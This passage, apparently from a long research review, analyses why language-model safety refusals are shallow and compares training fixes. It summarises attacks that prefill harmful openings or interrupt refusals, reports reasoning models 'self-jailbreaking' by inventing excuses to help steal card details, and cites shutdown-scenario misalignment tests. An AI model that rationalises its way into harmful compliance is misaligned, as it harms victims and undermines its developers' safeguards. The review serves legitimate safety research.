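The covariance is large when a change in the weights favors the tokens that lead to more harm. Suppose one weight in the example sets the log-odds of "Sure" against "Sorry", and another sets the choice of second token. The covariance is 0.25 for the first weight, so training makes "Sure" less likely. It is zero for the second weight, because expected harm is the same whichever second token is chosen.

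The same reasoning applies to longer responses. If the first $k$ tokens completely determine harm, later tokens contribute nothing to the gradient. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. When later tokens still affect harm slightly, their contribution to the gradient is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$. For small $\lambda$, and with separate parameters for each position, Young also finds that the trained model's KL divergence from the base model at token $t$ is at most proportional to $\lambda^2 I_t$. This would explain why Qi and colleagues found the divergence concentrated in the first few tokens.

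### A penalty for failing to recover

Young's proposed remedy adds a term to the loss that applies to later tokens as well:

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\left[1-\pi_\theta(y_t\in R \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

$R$ is a set of tokens that might begin a recovery, such as "Sorry", and $Q$ is a source of harmful openings. The penalty is high when the model is unlikely to recover from a harmful opening. The weight $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the discount $\gamma$, which is at most 1, reduces it for later tokens.

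Beyond the harm horizon, the best response to this penalty has a simple form. If the base model recovers with probability $p_0$, the trained model should recover with probability $p$, where

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \mu\gamma^{t-1}$$

Suppose the base model recovers 1% of the time. A log-odds shift of 5 raises this to about 60%. With a penalty weight of 5 and a discount of 0.9 per token, the shift at token 11 is only 5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1.74, which gives a recovery probability of about 5%. By token 51, the probability is almost back to 1%. Doubling the weight makes any given level of protection last only about seven tokens longer.

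Removing the discount would protect every position equally, but it would move the model away from the base model throughout the response. Young expects the model to lose some fluency or knowledge as a result. The required shift can also be large. If a long harmful opening has left the base model with a one-in-a-million chance of recovering, raising that chance to 50% takes a shift of about 13.8.

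These figures assume that each harmful opening is as common in $Q$ as in the model's own responses. Young notes that the shift grows as an opening becomes more common in $Q$ relative to those responses. If an opening is four times as common in $Q$, the recovery probability at token 11 is about 92% instead of 5%. The choice of openings can therefore matter as much as the penalty's weight.

The penalty also depends only on the probability of a recovery token. A model could lower the penalty by writing "Sorry" and then continuing the harmful answer, so a developer would still need to check the rest of the response.

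### Where the zero-gradient result applies

A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so the gradient can be exactly zero after the opening only if the harm score ignores everything the model might write later. A realistic score would be lower for a response that starts to comply and then refuses, and it might also depend on how useful the answer is, as StrongREJECT's does. Harm information at some later tokens would then be small but not zero.

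The two-token example can include this possibility. In the table, the model sometimes recovers after "Sure", and a recovered response counts as harmless.

| Chance of "Sure" | Chance of recovery after "Sure" | Harm information, first token | Harm information, second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 20% | 0.006 | 0.002 |

In the second row, training does act on the second token and makes recovery more likely. In the last row, the model has learned to open with a refusal, so it rarely samples a bad opening and gets little further training in recovery. Qi and colleagues gave this explanation for shallow refusal after RLHF. The point in a response at which harm becomes certain therefore depends partly on which responses the model samples, and could change with a different starting model or a set of requests that draws out more bad openings.

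The harm score also depends on training data, because developers usually estimate harm with a reward model. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, reward models trained on only the first half of each response were about as accurate on safety as those trained on full responses. If a reward model relies mainly on how responses open, the preference data makes the harm horizon come early. Young acknowledges that a reward model may have its own horizon.

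The theorem also covers less of post-training than its conclusion suggests. It concerns the gradient of expected harm over responses that the model samples. SFT instead has a loss at every token of a written response, including tokens after the point where harm is certain. DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, but it trains on fixed pairs, and its gradient includes every token of both responses. RLHF also normally keeps the model close to an SFT model, whereas Young's formula uses the base model as its reference. If SFT had taught the model to recover from bad openings, the KL penalty would help preserve that ability. So to explain why refusal is shallow after a full pipeline, we also need to explain what SFT failed to teach.

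The result about KL divergence, unlike the zero-gradient theorem, assumes that each token position has its own parameters. In a real model, all positions share the same weights, so training the opening also changes later tokens. In an appendix, Young argues that these changes are unrelated to safety because they have zero covariance with expected harm. But once harm is certain, expected harm is constant, so the covariance would be zero even if the model had become much more likely to apologize and stop. Young also predicts that an aligned model will be no better than its base model at recovering from harmful openings. That prediction doesn't follow from the zero covariance, and the paper doesn't test it.

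Young concludes that deeper refusal requires a new objective, not more data. But the proposed objective needs harmful openings that standard RLHF doesn't provide. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples supplied such openings and worked with the ordinary SFT loss. In the mathematics, the distribution of openings is part of the objective, though a developer would call it training data. The theorem therefore supports the claim that RLHF on the model's own responses teaches little recovery, but it doesn't show that the loss, rather than the data, is responsible.

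### Why SFT may leave later tokens unchanged

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation that covers SFT as well as DPO. A base model tends to continue a response in the way it began, which they call autoregressive consistency. After "I cannot help with", the model already assigns high probability to the rest of a refusal, so SFT changes its predictions for those tokens very little.

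The effect comes from how SFT adjusts a model's logits, the scores that the model computes for each candidate token and converts into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, SFT pushes its logit up with strength $1-p$. The push shrinks from 0.99 to 0.01 as the token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.99.

The theorem assumes that after some position $t_c$, the base model gives every next token in the training response a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. Each later token's contribution to the SFT gradient is then smaller than

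$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about $0.14C$. DPO's gradient combines the same kind of terms from the preferred and rejected responses, so a similar bound applies. The proof then shows by induction that later tokens stay predictable, and hence barely change, over many training steps.

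Real models don't meet this assumption. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound is $2C$, which restricts nothing because no token's contribution can exceed about $1.4C$. They describe the measurement as evidence for a softer version of the assumption. Even under that version, SFT pushes an average later token about half as hard as a very unlikely opening token, and a refusal has many more later tokens than opening ones.

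The proof also limits how far the weights can move during training. If the logits for opening tokens are no more sensitive to the weights than those for later tokens, a limit that keeps later probabilities within 0.01 of their original values also keeps the opening probabilities within about 0.07 of theirs. Teaching a base model to refuse requires a much larger change in the opening probabilities. Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds on the opening tokens, so their theorem doesn't establish the full contrast between a well-trained opening and an untrained remainder.

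The basic idea may still be right, and it suggests a remedy that doesn't change the SFT loss. A refusal is predictable after "I cannot" but very unlikely after the first steps of a harmful answer. If the training data includes refusals that begin after those steps, ordinary SFT will make large updates toward them. On this account, refusal is shallow because SFT is used on data in which refusals always begin at the start of the response.

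Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the safety data from Qi and colleagues. The first used plain refusals. The second placed each refusal after the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. The third placed it after a harmful passage that interrupted an earlier refusal. For each example in the third method, the team tried 32 random positions for the interruption and chose the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. All three methods used an SFT loss and the same ordinary requests. The table gives average attack success over three runs, with harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

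| Training | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Interrupted refusal, 25 tokens | Interrupted refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusals after interruptions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The plain-refusal version is close to the control missing from Qi and colleagues' experiment with recovery examples, and it remained highly vulnerable. So most of the improvement comes from the openings rather than from extra practice at refusing. This is strong evidence that changing the data can deepen refusal in a finished chat model without changing the basic loss.

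The model trained on harmful openings also became much more robust to interrupted refusals, though less so than the model trained on interruptions. Tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it gave similar results for interruptions, but on Gemma, training on interruptions gave weaker protection against harmful openings (13.8% attack success at 25 tokens, compared with 7.1%). The team didn't test random interruptions without selecting the worst one, so the benefit of that selection is unknown.

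These tests counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no standard refusal phrase. The training responses contain such phrases, so this measure may favor the models trained to recover. It would also count a response as safe if a refusal phrase were followed by more harmful content. The team didn't measure over-refusal.

### Does the gradient decay with position?

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues attribute shallow refusal to the position of tokens rather than their predictability. They argue that early tokens receive stronger training signals because they depend on less preceding text and influence everything that follows. After SFT, RLHF or DPO, the model would therefore keep more of its base behavior on later tokens.

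They define a way to measure the gradient at each position but report no measurements, so the central claim is untested. There is also reason to doubt it, because the transformer networks behind these models process early and late tokens through the same number of layers. A later position therefore doesn't by itself lengthen the path from the loss to the weights. Later tokens do draw on more context, but that needn't make their gradients smaller.

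Bach and colleagues counted what they call base-favored tokens instead of measuring gradients. The base model assigns these tokens a higher probability than the chat model does, and the researchers treat them as signs of incomplete safety training. In responses to harmful requests with adversarial openings, the count fell from about 45 at the start of the response to 35 after 15 tokens. For harmless requests, it fell from about 30 to 25.

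This measure can't show that training is incomplete. Probabilities sum to one, so whenever two models differ, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. Even a perfectly safe chat model would give some tokens a lower probability than the base model does, including the words the base model would have used to agree to help. The most frequent tokens of this kind in the study were punctuation and formatting. The study also compared a Llama-3.1-8B base model with a Llama-3-8B-Instruct chat model, so some differences may come from the change of release.

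A test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more informative. As the model generated each response, the team lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favored more than the chat model did, in proportion to the difference between the two. Attack success with four-token harmful openings fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and results on most general tests changed by no more than one or two points. Exaggerating the chat model's differences from the base model would probably not have helped so much if the chat model had learned nothing useful about harmful text beyond the opening. This suggests that post-training does teach some recovery, but too weakly to determine the response. But the intervention also pushed the model very far from the base model, and attack success alone doesn't show whether the model refused clearly or wrote something useless.

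Bach and colleagues then built a similar correction into training. At each position, their loss pulls the scores of 100 tokens favored by the base model towards zero. It also trains the model to match an exaggerated version of the original chat model. The table shows how often attacks succeed when the attacker supplies a full harmful opening.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
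| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Besides changing the loss, the new method trained the models on 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, the kind of text where recovery is needed. On Llama-2, recovery examples like those Qi and colleagues used reduced attack success to 0.8%, almost as low as the new method's 0.5%. A clearer test of the loss would compare it with SFT on the same harmful text in the three newer models, where the difference could be larger.

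### DPO can stop before refusal is likely

The criticism of DPO in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* concerns how long training continues to reinforce refusal. As before, $\rho(y)$ is the probability of a response under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. With a refusal as the preferred response $y_w$ and a harmful answer as the rejected response $y_l$, DPO multiplies its update by

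$$\frac{\rho(y_l)^\beta}{\rho(y_w)^\beta + \rho(y_l)^\beta}$$

This weight starts at one half and shrinks as the gap between the responses grows. Suppose training has made the refusal half as likely and the harmful answer a million times less likely. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, the weight is about 0.0014, so training on this pair has almost stopped even though the refusal is less likely than before. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which may also be harmful.

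The derivation treats a whole response as a single choice, so it doesn't show which tokens change. It explains how DPO could teach refusal weakly, but explaining why the refusal is shallow would require a further argument.

The proposed loss, called DOOR, replaces DPO's comparison with two separate terms:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, y_{l,<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\right)$$

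The first term is the SFT loss on recovery examples, where the harmful opening is cut off at a random point $k$. The second term makes the harmful answer less likely. The SFT gradient also shrinks as the refusal becomes almost certain, but not merely because one harmful answer has become rare. A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the refusal tokens whose probability under a DPO-trained model is highest relative to the reference model.

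The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it on 400 safety examples and 400 ordinary ones. The table shows the results for Llama. In the multi-turn attacks, a conversation moves gradually from harmless requests to a harmful one.

| Training | Attack success, harmful openings | Attack success, optimized suffixes | Attack success, multi-turn | Refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
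| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| SFT after harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

SFT with harmful openings accounted for most of the improvement against attacks that supply an opening, and the new terms added a few points. The multi-turn column covers only 94 conversations, so its differences could be due to chance. The optimized suffixes came from attacks on the original model, so they are a weaker test than attacks designed for each trained version. The XSTest rates may include justified refusals of unsafe questions, because the team describes its 350 prompts as safe but XSTest contains only 250 safe questions.

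The paper's appendix has the most useful comparison for separating the effects of data and method. It compares models trained with and without harmful openings in the data. The openings improved robustness with every method tested, but they helped DPO less than SFT, so the effect of the data depended on the method. This agrees with the gradient analysis. So does the finding that, after a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the tokens of a safe response less probability than the original model did.

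SFT with harmful openings also spread its changes to the model over later tokens, while DPO concentrated its changes at the start. However, all methods used the same learning rate, and DPO often needs a lower one. Janiak and colleagues found DPO among the safest methods on plainly worded harmful requests, so its weakness here may be specific to recovery or to these settings.

### Moving the decision to a later token

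If training changes a model most where it decides whether to comply, delaying that decision should move the change to later tokens. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and finally a reply. They used GRPO on multi-turn conversations, half harmful and half harmless, and rewarded only the last turn. In one version, the model earned the reward if its decision matched the known type of conversation and a reply followed. In another, a separate classifier judged the reply.

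Ma and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained model and the same chat model without the new RL, with both given the same instructions. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. This fits Young's analysis well, because the assessment gradually changes the expected outcome, the decision largely settles it, and later tokens have less effect on the reward.

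The result counts against the idea that early positions receive the most training simply because they come first. It doesn't distinguish as clearly between Young's explanation and that of Lyu and colleagues, because the reply also becomes more predictable once the model has written its decision. When the reward depends only on the decision, the experiment's design almost guarantees low divergence afterwards. The same pattern under the classifier's reward would be better evidence, since the content of the reply affects that reward.

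Two variations tested on Llama suggest that the decision matters. Removing the decision from the format, while keeping the assessment and the classifier's reward, made the model less safe on every test. Training only on the tokens up to the decision made the model slightly safer but moderately increased over-refusal. The model therefore didn't need direct training on its replies to make them safer.

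The full results also separate the effect of the format from the effect of training. The safety figures are averages over five sets of multi-turn attacks, and the trained version in the table used the reward based on the decision.

| Version | Safe replies, Llama | Over-refusal (XSTest), Llama | Safe replies, Qwen | Over-refusal (XSTest), Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.9% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 7.2% |
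| New format, no training | 66.3% | 8.0% | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| New format and RL | 90.4% | 20.4% | 93.4% | 26.4% |
| SFT | 75.9% | 14.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 10.4% | 80.2% | 26.0% |

For Qwen, the instructions alone account for more than half of the improvement. RL made both models safer than the format alone did, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 8.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 14.8% to 26.4% for Qwen. SFT and DPO used the same conversations, but SFT did better on Llama and DPO did better on Qwen.

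Tests by Ma and colleagues suggest that the explicit decision moves the weak point created by shallow refusal, although they present it as a way to remove that weak point. When they overwrote the decision, they could make the reply either safer or less safe. An attacker who can write the start of a model's response may also be able to write its decision, so models with this design still need training to recover from a bad decision.

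## The effects of pretraining and later fine-tuning

Most of the experiments so far took the starting model as given. Llama, Gemma and Qwen responded differently to the same methods in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, but the model families differ in too many ways for those tests to show why. Researchers who do some of the pretraining themselves can change one part of the pretraining text and keep everything else the same. Others start from finished chat models, train them on harmless tasks and measure how much of the refusal behavior remains.

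### The last text in pretraining

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, after it had been trained on about 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text: ordinary web pages, web pages chosen with a different filter, writing about norms and AI conduct, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational material. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six copies then received the same SFT, which included refusal examples, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

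After SFT, the copies refused harmful requests at similar rates (89.5% for the web version and 88.2% for the safety version). DPO then weakened refusal in both, but by different amounts. The table gives the drop in refusal rate, in percentage points, for both copies and for a version that skipped the extra 500 million tokens.

| Refusal lost during DPO | No extra text | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
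| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe questions | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety version was 1.3 points behind the web version after SFT but 6.9 points ahead after DPO. This 8.2-point change is an interaction between the pretraining text and the later training. A developer who tested only after SFT would have thought the two models were interchangeable, because they differed in how they would respond to more training. DPO changed the weights of both by almost exactly the same amount, so the safety version did not keep its refusals simply by changing less.

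The team compared all six versions with an F statistic, which divides the variation between versions by the variation between repeated runs of the same version. After SFT, it was 3.3. With six versions and three runs of each, identical versions would produce a value at least that high only about 4% of the time, so the versions probably differed slightly after SFT. The differences were much clearer after DPO, when the statistic was 16.4.

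Educational text also seemed to help, as safety text did. After DPO, the version trained on educational material had an overall refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from the safety version's, although its advantage was uneven across tests. The writing about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. Copying refusal phrases is therefore unlikely to explain the effect, and it is unclear what the safety and educational texts have in common that would.

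The order of the training text also mattered. Two more versions were trained on the same web and safety text in opposite orders. On XSTest's unsafe questions, DPO lowered refusal by 34.8 points in the version trained on the safety text last and by 50.7 points in the version trained on it first. Lu and colleagues found a similar advantage for safety text with Pythia-1B, another open model, with average losses of 25.3 points for the web version and 10.5 for the safety version.

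The advantage shrank as the model trained on more text before the final 500 million tokens. It was 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 at 504 billion (with a standard deviation of 4.5) and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. Large models usually train on trillions of tokens, so the choice of text for the last 500 million would probably have little effect on them. Even when web text came last, the model trained on 4 trillion tokens refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, compared with about 57% for the early version. Longer pretraining may therefore protect refusal much more than the choice of final text does, though the team did not design the experiment to test this.

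Some of the protection was a general tendency to refuse, whether or not a request was harmful. In a separate check, the safety version kept 13.5 points more refusal than the web version on OR-Bench's hard set of harmless or borderline requests, compared with 3.1 to 13.2 points more on the harmful sets. A classifier that judged the harm in the responses found at most a weak difference between the two versions. On Pythia, however, both versions over-refused equally.

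These results also show that DPO's effect depends heavily on the pairs it trains on. Janiak and colleagues got some of their safest models by training with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. In this experiment, training with the same loss removed more than a third of the web version's refusals, probably because UltraFeedback mainly rewards helpfulness.

### Pretraining designed for safety

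A developer might hope to prevent brittle refusal by removing harmful material from pretraining, so that the model has less to refuse. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested this idea in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. An answer was harmful only if it named a drug that could cause a given injury. They pretrained very small models on different versions of this world's text, then trained all of them to refuse harmful questions. Every model refused direct harmful questions.

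Filtering out the harmful statements did not make the refusals robust. Attacks that supplied the start of a response succeeded 30.6% of the time, and attacks succeeded 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. The models had still been trained on ordinary descriptions of side effects, from which they could infer the harmful answers. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings resulted in even higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

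Li and colleagues proposed adding safety judgments to the pretraining text instead. A small classifier labels each passage of up to about 100 words as safe or unsafe, and the model learns to produce these labels as it reads and writes. If a passage is unsafe, the text ends after the label. The post-training data uses the same format, so the model regularly checks its own response. In the artificial world, this lowered the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2% without reducing accuracy on safe questions.

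The team also pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text with these labels. To isolate the effect of pretraining, they compared it with a model that saw the labels only in post-training. The model that saw them in both stages recognized 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the other. It also better resisted optimized prompts and attacks that supplied the opening of its response. Both models remained robust after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, so early exposure to the labels added little protection against ordinary further training. The models did differ after fine-tuning on harmful data.

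Much of the protection also depended on the company that hosts the model. In the main tests, the host mixed about 30 of the original post-training examples into each customer's data and made the model begin every response with a safety check. Without these two measures, attack success after harmless fine-tuning rose from zero to 20.75%. Pretraining with labels was therefore only a partial defense for open models, whose users control both the training and the prompt format.

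*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) measures a different behavior, how often models choose a misaligned action over an aligned one when given scenarios such as an impending shutdown. The team pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with varying amounts of text about AI systems. A model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Making synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems roughly 1% of the text lowered this to 9%. The documents described scenarios like those in the test, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the team had written no documents.

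Part of the effect survived identical SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents. But post-training could change how the models ranked. Documents about badly behaved AI systems raised the rate of misaligned actions from 45% to 51% before post-training, yet the model trained on them chose such actions less often than the ordinary model afterward. As in Lu and colleagues' experiment, test results from one stage would be a misleading guide to the next.

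These questions test for deception and power-seeking, not whether a model refuses to help a user cause harm. Tice and colleagues suggest that their post-training sometimes failed to improve the scores because its safety examples were about dangerous requests. If so, the two kinds of behavior can change separately, and a model's lower misalignment score is weak evidence that its refusals are more robust.

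The effect also weakened in a larger pipeline. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained models about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents, then gave them reasoning training. The models still ranked in the expected order on the original two-choice questions, but with smaller gaps. On most tests of realistic conversations, whether the documents had described good or bad behavior made little difference. Average scores on agentic tasks, in which a model acts over several steps, were about the same with or without the documents.

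OpenAI gave these models no safety training so that it could isolate the effect of the documents. It also did not measure refusal of harmful requests separately. The experiment therefore can't show whether such documents would make later refusal training more durable, an effect seen with OLMo.

### Further training on harmless tasks

When a model that has learned to refuse is fine-tuned on a new task, the training objective affects how much refusal it loses. The size of this effect depends on the task and the amount of training. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests, the six objectives diverged clearly only in the longer runs, and their averages across all amounts of training were close. The table shows the lowest and highest averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a margin of error of about 1 to 2 points.

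| Training task | Lowest attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 6.8% (ORPO) | 11.5% (KL-regularized) |
| Engineering questions | 10.8% (conditional fine-tuning) | 12.4% (inoculation prompting) |
| Legal reasoning | 11.8% (inoculation prompting) | 12.3% (SFT, DPO and conditional fine-tuning) |
| Cybersecurity | 11.2% (inoculation prompting) | 12.4% (SFT) |

Only mathematics shows a clear difference. The strongest claim about objectives therefore rests mainly on the longer runs, especially those with mathematics.

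ORPO's training data included unsafe rejected responses, but these can't fully explain its advantage there. DPO also used them, and its average attack success was 9.1%, slightly above SFT's 8.5%. The examples may have helped only in combination with ORPO's loss. Training ORPO with harmless but incorrect rejected answers would test this.

The result for KL regularization is harder to explain. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe it as limiting the growth of vulnerability, yet it has the highest average on mathematics. The paper's formula subtracts the KL term from the loss, which would reward moving away from the reference model. That is probably a misprint, but even with the correct sign, the penalty may have been too weak to matter, because its weight was only 0.001. All the runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so training every weight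 could give different results.

The content of harmless fine-tuning data also matters. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that such data weakens refusal more when the model represents it similarly to the data used for safety training. A developer who knows what the safety data looked like could therefore estimate in advance which tasks are risky, but customers of a closed model usually can't.

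Another explanation is that a few unusual examples weaken refusal because their updates conflict with those that taught the model to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) compares harmless subsets chosen for high conflict, for low conflict, or at random, and finds that all three weaken refusal to a comparable degree, so removing the conflicting examples doesn't prevent the damage. This is consistent with the evidence on similarity, because a whole dataset can resemble the safety data even when its individual examples differ little in conflict.

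Changing how a model learns from the same harmless data can also help preserve refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics substantially weakened refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. A method that limited changes in the internal patterns behind refusal preserved it much better and kept mathematics scores competitive.

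### Learning to reason

Harmless reasoning training can weaken refusal even on plainly worded requests. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, built on Qwen, Llama and Phi-4. Attack success rates on StrongREJECT rose from below 5% before reasoning training to between about 60% and 95% after it, without any jailbreak. The threshold for a successful attack was low (2 on a five-point harm scale), but it was the same before and after training.

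Many of these models justified harmful requests in their own reasoning and then complied. Given a request for a way to steal customers' card details, one model wrote that this was a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional, and answered. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and found it in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The researchers also asked three of the models to classify the requests, and the models labelled 95% to 99% of them as unsafe.

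So the models could still recognize harmful requests. To test whether the excuses affected the outcome, the researchers replaced individual excuses with newly generated sentences that contained none. The original sentences made the model's internal activity appear more compliant and weakened its signal for harm, while the replacements had almost no effect. Strengthening that signal after an excuse also increased refusals. But many successful attacks involved no excuses, so excuses account for only part of the damage.

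The reasoning format itself probably doesn't make refusal brittle. When Nguyen and colleagues used SFT on responses that reasoned about safety, attacks succeeded less often. s1.1 also learned from written reasoning through SFT, but its 1,000 examples covered science, mathematics and puzzles. When Yong and Bach added 50 safety examples and retrained the 7-billion-parameter version, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway.

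This is good evidence that a small change in the data can prevent most of the loss without a new training objective. The safety examples were included throughout the reasoning training, rather than used to repair the model afterwards.

### Whether on-policy training protects refusal

RL has a theoretical advantage over SFT in preserving old behavior. Chen and colleagues express both methods as ways of moving the model $\pi_\theta$ towards an ideal model $\pi^*$ for the new task:

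$$\text{SFT: } \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right], \qquad \text{RL: } \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*\right]$$

The order of the models in the brackets matters because KL divergence averages over responses from the first one. SFT penalizes the model for giving low probability to any response that the ideal model would write, so it may have to take probability from old behavior to cover all of those responses. RL penalizes the model for writing responses that the ideal model would avoid, so it can satisfy the objective by shifting towards good responses it already sometimes writes and leaving the rest of its behavior unchanged.

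In the two-peak version of their simulation, Chen and colleagues trained the model until it covered 90% of the peak for the new task. Training with the SFT objective lost 12% of the overlap with the old peak, while training with the RL objective left that peak largely intact. From experiments with real models, they concluded that RL's losses were smaller mainly because it used on-policy responses, but they averaged those losses across many abilities.

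Direct measurements of refusal are less encouraging. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train their web and safety versions to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web version and 6.1 in the safety version, although both learned the task equally well. On a second arithmetic task, it fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. Yong and Bach also found that attacks often succeeded against two reasoning models that they list as trained only with RL.

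Training on on-policy responses therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests, probably because its own responses to arithmetic problems contain no such refusals. RL can preserve how the model answers arithmetic problems and still change shared weights that affect refusal. The usual KL penalty has the same limitation, since developers calculate it on the requests used for training. Including some harmful requests in the RL data, with a reward for refusing them, would address this directly.

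None of these results shows that RL damages refusal as much as SFT does. The 32.2-point loss under DPO came from different data and a different amount of training. The reasoning models came from different developers, who used different starting models and tasks. A fair test would train two copies of one chat model on the same arithmetic problems, one with SFT and the other with RL, until both solved equally many, and then compare their refusal rates.

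### Learning rates and added safety examples

Settings that researchers often hold fixed can change how much refusal a model loses. Lowering the learning rate for DPO from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ reduced the loss of refusal in both of Lu and colleagues' versions, but the gap between them remained. Qi and colleagues had already shown that increasing the learning rate gradually could prevent much of the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data.

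A high learning rate can also undermine safety training itself. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ made reasoning models more vulnerable and worse at reasoning. A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best balance of safety and ability, with over-refusal no higher than 12%.

Adding safety examples to the new training data is often more practical than changing the loss. But in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), adding too many made models reject harmless questions, so the researchers looked for ways to select the most useful ones. In the study of reasoning models, mixing harmless requests into the safety data greatly reduced over-refusal, while attack success stayed between 4.0% and 7.3%. This supports mixing harmless requests with safety examples in SFT, though Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against it in DPO.

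### Whether gradient descent makes refusal fragile

If all these methods weaken refusal, the cause may be something they share. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fragility is "an intrinsic geometric property of gradient descent", the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its loss. Their theory explains how training on a harmless task could damage refusal even if the first updates don't affect it.

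A model has billions of weights, and the theory assumes that only a few directions of change strongly affect a given safety behavior. For a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, the damage is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how strongly the model's response probabilities react to a change in its weights along each direction. A random update would barely move the weights along the few sensitive directions, so harmless training might be safe if its updates were random.

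Springer and colleagues set out three conditions under which fine-tuning on a new task weakens safety. Safety must depend on a small number of highly sensitive directions, the first updates for the new task must almost entirely avoid those directions, and the curvature of the new task's loss must gradually bend the path of training towards them.

With a single sensitive direction, the calculation resembles that for a car accelerating from rest. If the bend produces a constant acceleration $\gamma$, the weights move $\gamma t^2/2$ in that direction after training for time $t$. With sensitivity $\lambda$, the damage is

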